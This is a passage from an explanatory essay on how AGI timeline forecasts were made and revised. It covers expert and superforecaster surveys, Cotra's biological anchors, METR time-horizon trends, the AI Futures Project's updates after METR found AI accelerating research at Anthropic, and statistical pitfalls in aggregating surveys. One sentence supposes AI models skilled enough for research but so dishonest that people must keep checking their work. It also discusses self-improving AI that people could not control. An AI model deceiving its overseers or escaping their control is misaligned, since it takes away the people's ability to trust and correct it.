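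As with Bostrom's definition, someone has to judge whether this one has been met, so the panel forecast whether more than half of its own members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The use of this format elsewhere in the survey has caused some dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Assuming it happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

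It would be easy to read this as "experts give AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2050", but the 50 per cent applies only to futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 by the chance that it comes by that year if it does:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 (%) | Overall chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 | 0.80 × 25 = 20 |
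| 2050 | 50 | 0.80 × 50 = 40 |
| 2065 | 75 | 0.80 × 75 = 60 |
| 2100 | 100 | 0.80 × 100 = 80 |

The overall median is the year when the right-hand column reaches 50 per cent. This happens when the middle column reaches 62.5 per cent (50/0.80), halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation puts the overall median at about 2057. The correction is larger when the chance of arrival is lower. A forecaster who gave AGI a 45 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 would have no overall median this century, even if she expected it by 2035 in the cases where it came.

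This is only approximate for the panel as a whole, because the 80 per cent and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. But it gives a fairer comparison with Metaculus, whose forecast isn't conditional on arrival. (In early 2025 its users gave a 1.7 per cent probability to dates after 2199.) When the panel answered, Metaculus's median was probably still around 2033, some 24 years before the experts' overall median. The definitions could explain a good part of that gap, because Metaculus's tasks, such as passing exams and building a model car, are much less demanding than beating the top tenth of workers in every office job.

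Superforecasters appear to have changed their expectations considerably since the 2022 tournament. Their LEAP answers imply a 40 per cent overall chance of AGI by 2047, whereas in the tournament they gave a 20.5 per cent chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050. In 2022 they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, but in 2026 they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. The questions and respondents differed, so the comparison can't show that any particular superforecaster changed her mind.

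For that, LEAP has a better measure, though it concerns AI's effects and not its arrival date. The panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, of the epoch, is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level changed as follows:

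| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts and closed about half of the gap between them. Their most common choice for the likeliest level changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11 per cent lowered theirs by more than one level, and the other 74 per cent moved by one level or less.

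The ninth wave turned to other subjects, including catastrophic risk, democratic backsliding and cybercrime, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes.

### The public

The public began with the lowest expectations of the three LEAP groups and raised them least. It also expects slower technical progress, at least in the long run. In the same wave, the panel predicted when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

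When the survey opened, the best model could handle tasks of an hour and a half. The three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, with the public expecting three hours, experts 3.4 and superforecasters 3.5. The public therefore expected the length to double in about eight months, but then to take roughly another decade to go from three hours to eight. Perhaps people extend a recent trend for a few months, and for longer forecasts fall back on a general sense that big changes take a long time. A model passed three hours before the survey closed, and Todd found that most of the panel's benchmark forecasts have been too slow.

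The LEAP results don't show how many members of the public have no view on AGI. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, recorded "don't know" answers when it asked whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of those who replied, 45 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely, 49 per cent thought it somewhat or very unlikely, and 6 per cent said they didn't know. This was a canvassing and not a representative national poll, so the low "don't know" figure may not hold for the general public. The near-even split also doesn't mean that individual respondents thought the chances were even, because someone who answered "somewhat likely" could have meant 55 per cent or 80.

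## What evidence moved individual forecasters, and why do they still disagree?

Surveys and forecasting platforms show when a group's estimates changed, but rarely why. Some individual forecasters publish the calculations behind their dates, so readers can see which assumption changed and how much it moved the date.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI. Nobody had built such a system, so she used biology to guess how much computation the training would need. Several of her guesses, or anchors, started from the human brain's rate of calculation and differed in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The largest covered the calculations done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. She took a weighted average of the anchors.

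Next she estimated how fast the supply would grow. Companies spend more on training each year, each dollar buys more calculations, and better algorithms get more out of each calculation. Multiplying these trends gives the growth of *effective compute*. She then forecast when effective compute would reach the requirement, with a median of about 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with data that the research group Epoch AI collected afterwards. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation. The big error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow by about 30 per cent a year, but it tripled each year.

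The gap between the AI of 2020 and her requirement was about a trillionfold. With constant growth of 3.6-fold a year, closing it takes 22 years, until 2042, and with 10.7-fold it takes 12 years, until 2032. John Crox did this calculation properly in 2025 by putting Epoch's figures into Davidson's version of the model, which moved its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68 per cent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow problem with a clear score but might struggle with a system nobody had yet trained. She wrote then that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that the measured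 rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so there was little efficiency left to gain on that task and much more to gain at the frontier.

The choice of anchors, which many critics attacked, turned out to matter little. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and using only the human-brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the more useful criticism that the model used single values for key growth rates. Its output therefore couldn't reflect uncertainty about them, and it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

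### From coding tasks to automated research

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from tests of AI models, which were more direct evidence than the brain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks that skilled people have also done, and records how long the people took. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes on half its attempts. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's best model had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024 and an hour and a half a year later. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, close to the most that METR could then measure with its tasks.

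METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* gives a later estimate of about three and a half months for recent models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

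In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this trend to forecast dates. The forecasters extend it to the task length that they think corresponds to an *Automated Coder*, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. They allow for slower growth in chips, investment or energy, which would bend the trend down, and for AI that speeds up AI research, which would bend it up. They also think horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

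The model then estimates how long it takes to get from an Automated Coder to a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary. Such a system needs coding skill and research taste, which is the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Once AI does all the research, superintelligence follows within months in some runs of the model, while in others progress stalls until more computation becomes available. The forecasters run the model many times with different input values, and they say that only some of these values come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

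One of the hardest things to guess is what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guess was that engineers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, so AI had added 1 to a normal speed of 1. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that full automation meant a twentyfold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

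The date this calculation gives depends heavily on the guesses used. Anthropic's surveys of its own employees, corrected for one unusually strong model, imply a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. If the speed-up had been only 1.04-fold, the lowest figure in a METR study, the date would be spring 2030. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it.

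### How the project's forecasts moved

The forecasts moved later during 2025. The model behind *AI 2027*, published in April, gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April model had. A change in the modelling accounted for more of this shift than new evidence about AI did. The forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before it could do all the coding.

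In 2026 the medians for the Automated Coder came back:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. New models had stayed on the steep recent trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough to lower his requirement for full automation, from an AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on three-year tasks to one that does so on one-year tasks. With a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, so it accounts for perhaps a third of the change in his forecast.

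The August changes were smaller. Part of the shift may come from a newly explicit assumption, which some forecasters had not made before, that development would go as fast as technically feasible. The forecasters found it encouraging that extrapolations of time horizons, engineer speed-ups and company revenue all gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because the same person chose the inputs for all three. Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance for October 2070.

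A much larger change came less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Between August and November, Kokotajlo brought his forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher forward by about a year. In August he had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. His August date of November 2027 was for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, so comparing that date with his November forecast understates how far he moved.

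### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

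The evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI.

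Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which is about the original pace plus 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, the December 2025 revision had moved the model in the wrong direction by reducing the speed-up expected before full automation. The forecasters examined several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

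Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Training computation keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to supply all the extra progress. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. They would also use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and informal reports from the staff suggest about twelve times.

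This was well beyond what some close observers had expected. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called a fourfold gain very unlikely, and said that anyone who believed in one should have much shorter timelines. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI assistance was probably too weak to explain how good Mythos Preview was. Only one of the 18 researchers Anthropic surveyed considered that model a replacement for an entry-level research scientist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the company's public report in August had put the speed-up below 2x, while METR calculated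 1.97x from an indicator in the private version.

The central estimate is strong evidence for earlier dates, but the interval around it matters. If progress had sped up only 1.3-fold and AI caused 80 per cent of that, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so 1.24 would give little reason to change a forecast. Lifland and colleagues mostly worked from 1.7.

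They also tried several simpler extrapolations, based on research taste, staff reports about productivity, and the share of Anthropic's research that AI does. These put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median was February 2027. Again, the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them start from data about the same company in the same year.

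### Where other forecasters stand

Other people's forecasts are harder to compare because they usually name different milestones. The table gives the most recent dated forecasts. All the November ones came after METR's report.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
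| Paul Christiano, November | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |
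| Demis Hassabis, October | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February | Over 90% of 2025 job roles automatable | Median 2033 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, offer the clearest comparison because they debated the same milestone on the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They agreed that the difference between 20 and 50 per cent was not huge, and that even the lower figure justified serious planning. Their dates alone, 2040 for Erdil and 2027 for Kokotajlo, make them seem much further apart.

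Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He uses "superintelligence" to mean systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling them. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report and others should have changed their forecasts months earlier. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. He is cautious because the data are noisy, and a small error about how fast progress is accelerating makes a large difference to the date.

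Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is not in the table because his recent statements are more about the pace of progress than a date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts forecasts by well-known researchers, including Amodei, whose forecast moved later during 2025. Almost everyone on the chart who changed their forecast that year also moved it later, but everyone who changed it between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Brinsa recounts that in September 2026 Amodei warned that AI was doing more and more of the work of developing its successors, and urged AI companies to slow down.

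The 59 safety leaders answered a survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival. The survey defined AGI as a system that could do more than 90 per cent of the job roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it. Half of the leaders gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for a 50 per cent chance of AGI, and nobody gave a date after 2045. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had given an average date of 2047, but for the stricter milestone of AI that could do every task.

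Their agreement is weak evidence about AGI, because their opinions about it affected whether they were invited. People who expect AGI in a century have less reason to make a career of AI safety, and the organisers chose their guests from people with such careers. One critic estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of the thinking in the field, and said the organisers had partly picked people who already shared their outlook. The 59 also include only those who let the organisers publish their answers. The survey is a good record of what this group believed in February, nine months before METR's report.

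### Whether the trends will continue

Several of the short timelines depend on trends that are only a few years old. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* includes as one possible path, they would get there in mid-2030. Both dates are for tasks that a model completes half the time, and an employer would want a higher success rate.

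Kokotajlo expects growth to continue partly because, he thinks, critics have spent a decade announcing limits that deep learning then overcame. He still takes two current weaknesses seriously: AI needs far more data than people to learn the same thing, and it doesn't keep learning on the job. Lifland forecasts later dates than his model produces, to allow for possible data shortages and undiscovered mistakes in the model. He made the same adjustment with the *AI 2027* model and was glad he did.

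The history of biological anchors supports both of them to some extent. The general trend Cotra described continued, so the people who expected it to break were wrong. But one badly estimated growth rate threw her date off by about twenty years, and a similar mistake could throw off a forecast for 2027 in the other direction.

### Whether automated research feeds on itself

Erdil says he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about a *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, AI systems use a fixed stock of computing power to make better AI systems, which use the same stock more efficiently, and so on until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening in the next three years and thinks the current evidence is "not sufficient to give high credence to that". Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

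Whether AI progress becomes explosive depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much more research the next improvement takes. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities takes twelve months, every doubling makes research twice as fast, and each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. The second doubling then takes nine months and the third less than seven. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, so infinitely many would fit into four years unless some other limit stopped them. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, and the explosion never starts.

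Nobody has measured these rates well for the AI systems that matter. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. One year of faster progress is also consistent with the start of either path. A factory that replaces its hand tools with machines speeds up once, and whether it keeps speeding up depends on how much those machines help in making the next set.

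The amount of computing available for experiments makes a large difference here. In Cotra's simple model, researchers who work a hundred times as fast but have no additional computing produce only ten times as much research. Lifland expects AI companies with abundant AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments, which would weaken the constraint. The feedback fizzled out in many runs of the project's December model, so its forecasters already accept that this could happen but disagree with Erdil about how likely it is.

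### What benchmarks show about real work

METR's November update also covered tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by the models and found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned what benchmarks prove, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

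Designing a good evaluation is close to what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, so this is evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. But in August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on problems with checkable answers. Both findings could hold if models choose well only when they can check their choices.

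So it matters how much of AI research has checkable answers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies to critics of his forecast of superintelligence by 2030. Cindy Wu objects that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that turning vague goals into measures a system can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a system predicts unseen text, how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that methods invented for one of these measures have usually helped with others, as when an architecture designed for translation turned out to generate images.

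Patel's reply is more convincing about progress on known measures than about choosing new ones, which was Wu's question. But a system wouldn't have to be good at everything to speed up AI research. A reader called Jim, who uses AI at work every day, told Patel "this is not what I am seeing at all". Like many sceptics, Patel accepts that current models are worse than people at almost every job, including video editing. He expects them to get very good at machine-learning research first, and then to produce successors that can do the rest. If he is right, an AI assistant's poor performance in an ordinary office is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

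The same problem affects measures of productivity. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa started from a report that Anthropic was producing eight times as much code as before. If coding had taken up half of a researcher's time, the researcher would now be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive under a standard economic model. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One objection is that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often, in which case much of the extra code adds little.

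### Robots, chips and customers

Some of the remaining disagreement between forecasters is about physical work. Several of the safety leaders said they gave later dates because of jobs such as construction and hairdressing, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. Erdil's forecast of 2040 is for full automation, including physical work. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

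Chips and power stations also take longer to build than software. In their model, Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for slower growth in computing power but leave out the possibility that AI will also automate chip production. Lifland thinks this could matter within about a year of full coding automation, which is one reason he expects the final stage to go faster than it does in the model.

Revenue is a rough test of whether customers find the systems useful enough to pay for all this. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that the leading companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The forecasters give the method some weight but note that every earlier technology boom levelled off. By August they expected Anthropic's revenue growth to slow from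 tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold.

Safety problems could also slow progress, even if nobody decides to pause. Halstead suggests that AI models may be skilled enough to do research but so unreliable or dishonest that people have to keep checking their work. A deliberate slowdown would have a larger effect. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both call for one, but they assumed there wouldn't be one when they made their forecasts, the project's November dates and Christiano's one-in-three estimate.

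## How much do the wording and the statistics change the answer?

Some of the difference between forecasts has nothing to do with evidence about AI. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2047 when Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every task, and 2116 when they asked about machines being able to take over every occupation. They assigned the questions at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held very different views about AI. The wording and context of the question changed the answer by 69 years, more than five times the change over a year that included ChatGPT's release.

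### Tasks and occupations

The two definitions are nearly the same. Both exclude cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

If machines could do each of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply than the surgeon, they could do the surgeon's job, unless combining the tasks is a separate difficulty. But combining them is arguably a task too, so HLMI should imply full automation. It is less certain that full automation implies HLMI, because people also do things that belong to no job. A consistent forecaster would date full automation no later than HLMI, so the survey dates are in the wrong order as well as too far apart.

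In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asks whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". He adds that AI would be doing the AI research for two of those generations.

Grace's team offers several possible explanations without choosing one. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the other group may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. But in a reanalysis by Adamczewski, the full-automation curve reaches 20 per cent in 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50. For disruption to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to give it a chance of about 60 per cent in under three decades, even if it always stopped automation completely.

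The order of the questions may matter more. Before asking about full automation, the team asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. The HLMI group did not do this exercise. A survey could test the effect by asking some people to name the hardest task they can think of before they estimate when HLMI will arrive.

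In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more possibilities, based on their experience testing the questions. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may assume that an occupation counts only once employers have adopted the machines. Sarma and colleagues made the second mistake in a published review, so a researcher who spends 15 minutes on the whole survey could easily make it too.

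Another result from the survey gives weak support to the earlier date, 2047. The team asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The support is weak because reaching human level in one research area should be easier than reaching it in every task, and respondents may misjudge how far there is to go.

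Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the previous survey, also based its headline date only on the answers about tasks, because nobody had analysed the answers about occupations yet. It warned that this date was probably earlier than an overall estimate would be.

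### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey contained a second randomised comparison. Half the respondents saw three probabilities and gave a number of years for each (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half saw three periods and gave a probability for each (the fixed-years version). Each person kept the same version throughout. These were the median answers about HLMI, before any curve fitting:

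| What the respondent saw | Median answer |
|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years |
| Within 10 years | 10% |
| Within 20 years | 30% |
| Within 40 years | 50% |

People asked for a year put the 50 per cent point 20 years away. Those asked for a probability gave only 30 per cent at 20 years, and their median answer reached 50 per cent at 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, which put the two groups' 50 per cent dates 17 and 34 years away, at about 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

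The same thing happened with single occupations. For retail salespeople, the typical person in the fixed-years group gave a 50 per cent chance by 2043, while about 85 per cent of the fixed-probabilities group gave an earlier date for a 50 per cent chance.

It isn't clear why the two versions produce different answers, or which version is right. Respondents may treat the periods they are offered as hints, so that someone who sees "40 years" infers that a sensible person could still be in doubt by then. People may also hesitate to type a high probability for something so strange, whereas in the fixed-probabilities version they are given the 90 per cent and only have to name a year.

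If researchers had a settled timeline in mind, they could use it to give either kind of answer, and the two groups would agree. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion here is "undefined or unstable", and that the answers therefore vary partly for reasons other than disagreement. That seems right for many respondents, who probably work out an answer when they see the question. He still thinks it useful to combine the versions, as the original team did.

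### Turning three answers into a curve

A respondent gives three points, and the analyst must fill in the rest of the curve. Grace's team used a gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero and rise towards 100 per cent. Two numbers fix the shape of a gamma curve, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually misses the third. The team therefore used the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability.

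This method treats a miss of five percentage points the same everywhere, although moving from 94 to 99 per cent is a much larger change of opinion than moving from 50 to 55. One respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, or odds of nine to one, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, or odds of thousands to one. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits like this for more than 15 per cent of the data.

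He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, using software he had developed. He also tried other standard families and another way of measuring the errors. None of this changed the group result much, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable. The fit matters for estimating what one researcher thinks, but it can't explain a gap of decades between surveys.

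### Combining the curves

The next step, combining the forecasts, matters more. An analyst can combine the probabilities that people give for each year, or the years that they give for each probability. Both could be called "averaging the forecasts", but they can give very different dates.

Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly from the end of 2026 to the end of 2034, so her median is the end of 2030. Another spreads his evenly from the end of 2030 to the end of 2110, so his median is the end of 2070.

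| By the end of | First forecaster (%) | Second forecaster (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 2033 | 87.5 | 3.75 | 45.6 |
| 2034 | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| 2050 | 100 | 25 | 62.5 |
| 2070 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 2110 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average probability passes 50 per cent during 2034, so the group's median is 2034. Averaging the two median years instead gives (2030 + 2070)/2 = 2050, which is 16 years later even though neither forecaster's view has changed.

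Averaging probabilities favours the more confident forecaster. The first forecaster's probability reaches 100 per cent within eight years, which almost by itself pushes the average past 50 per cent. If the second forecaster were the more confident one, the group date would be late. For example, if she gave 50 per cent by 2030 but only 80 per cent by 2070, rising steadily in between, and he were certain that AGI would arrive between the end of 2065 and the end of 2075, the average would reach 50 per cent in 2068.

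The two methods also leave different amounts of uncertainty. In the original example, averaging probabilities gives an 80 per cent interval from 2028 to 2094. Averaging years at each level of probability gives 2033 to 2068, which is narrower than the second forecaster's own interval. If you don't know which forecaster to believe, the wider interval better reflects your uncertainty, because it allows for either of them being right.

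Averaging years also gives misleading results with real survey answers. Among the people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 per cent chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000, because a handful of the answers were enormous.

Grace's team averages probabilities, which avoids this problem but barely reflects differences between very small probabilities. Forecasts of 1 and 10 per cent average 5.5 per cent, and forecasts of 0.1 and 10 per cent average 5.05, even though the lower forecast in the second pair is ten times smaller than in the first. Some specialists prefer to multiply the odds and take the root (the square root for two forecasts), which gives 3.2 per cent for the first pair and 1.0 for the second. Adamczewski couldn't use that method here because so many respondents, or their fitted curves, gave effectively 0 or 100 per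 cent, and a single forecast like that would decide the combined result.

He used the median instead, taking the middle probability for each year. Taking the middle year for each probability gives the same curve, so the analyst no longer has to choose between the two methods. The median curve is steeper than the mean curve, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. He has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement.

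His largest change was to merge the task and occupation questions and give them equal weight. The table compares his result with his reconstruction of the original method. The reconstruction gives a date of 2110 for full automation, compared with 2116 in the published paper.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
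| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 26-year shift in the researchers' date, from 2047 to 2073, comes from adding the occupation answers, not from better statistics. When Adamczewski analyses the two questions separately, his method gives 50 per cent dates very similar to the original ones. The choice between mean and median mostly affects the ends of the curve, such as whether an 80 per cent chance of full automation takes one century or eight.

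Merging the questions makes sense if they are two attempts to ask about the same event, and it stops people from quoting whichever date they prefer. It's harder to justify if respondents took "occupations" to include adoption, because 2073 would then combine forecasts of two different events. His advice to report a range and the extent of disagreement is easier to accept. In his merged results, the middle half of experts put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 per cent.

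Even the range understates how divided the answers about full automation are. When respondents are asked how likely it is by 2080 or 2100, their answers form two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty, so an average of 50 per cent would be close to very few of them. The answers about HLMI are more evenly spread.

### When a share of votes became a probability

Forecasts can also change meaning after people have given them. In the first wave of the LEAP panel in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent.

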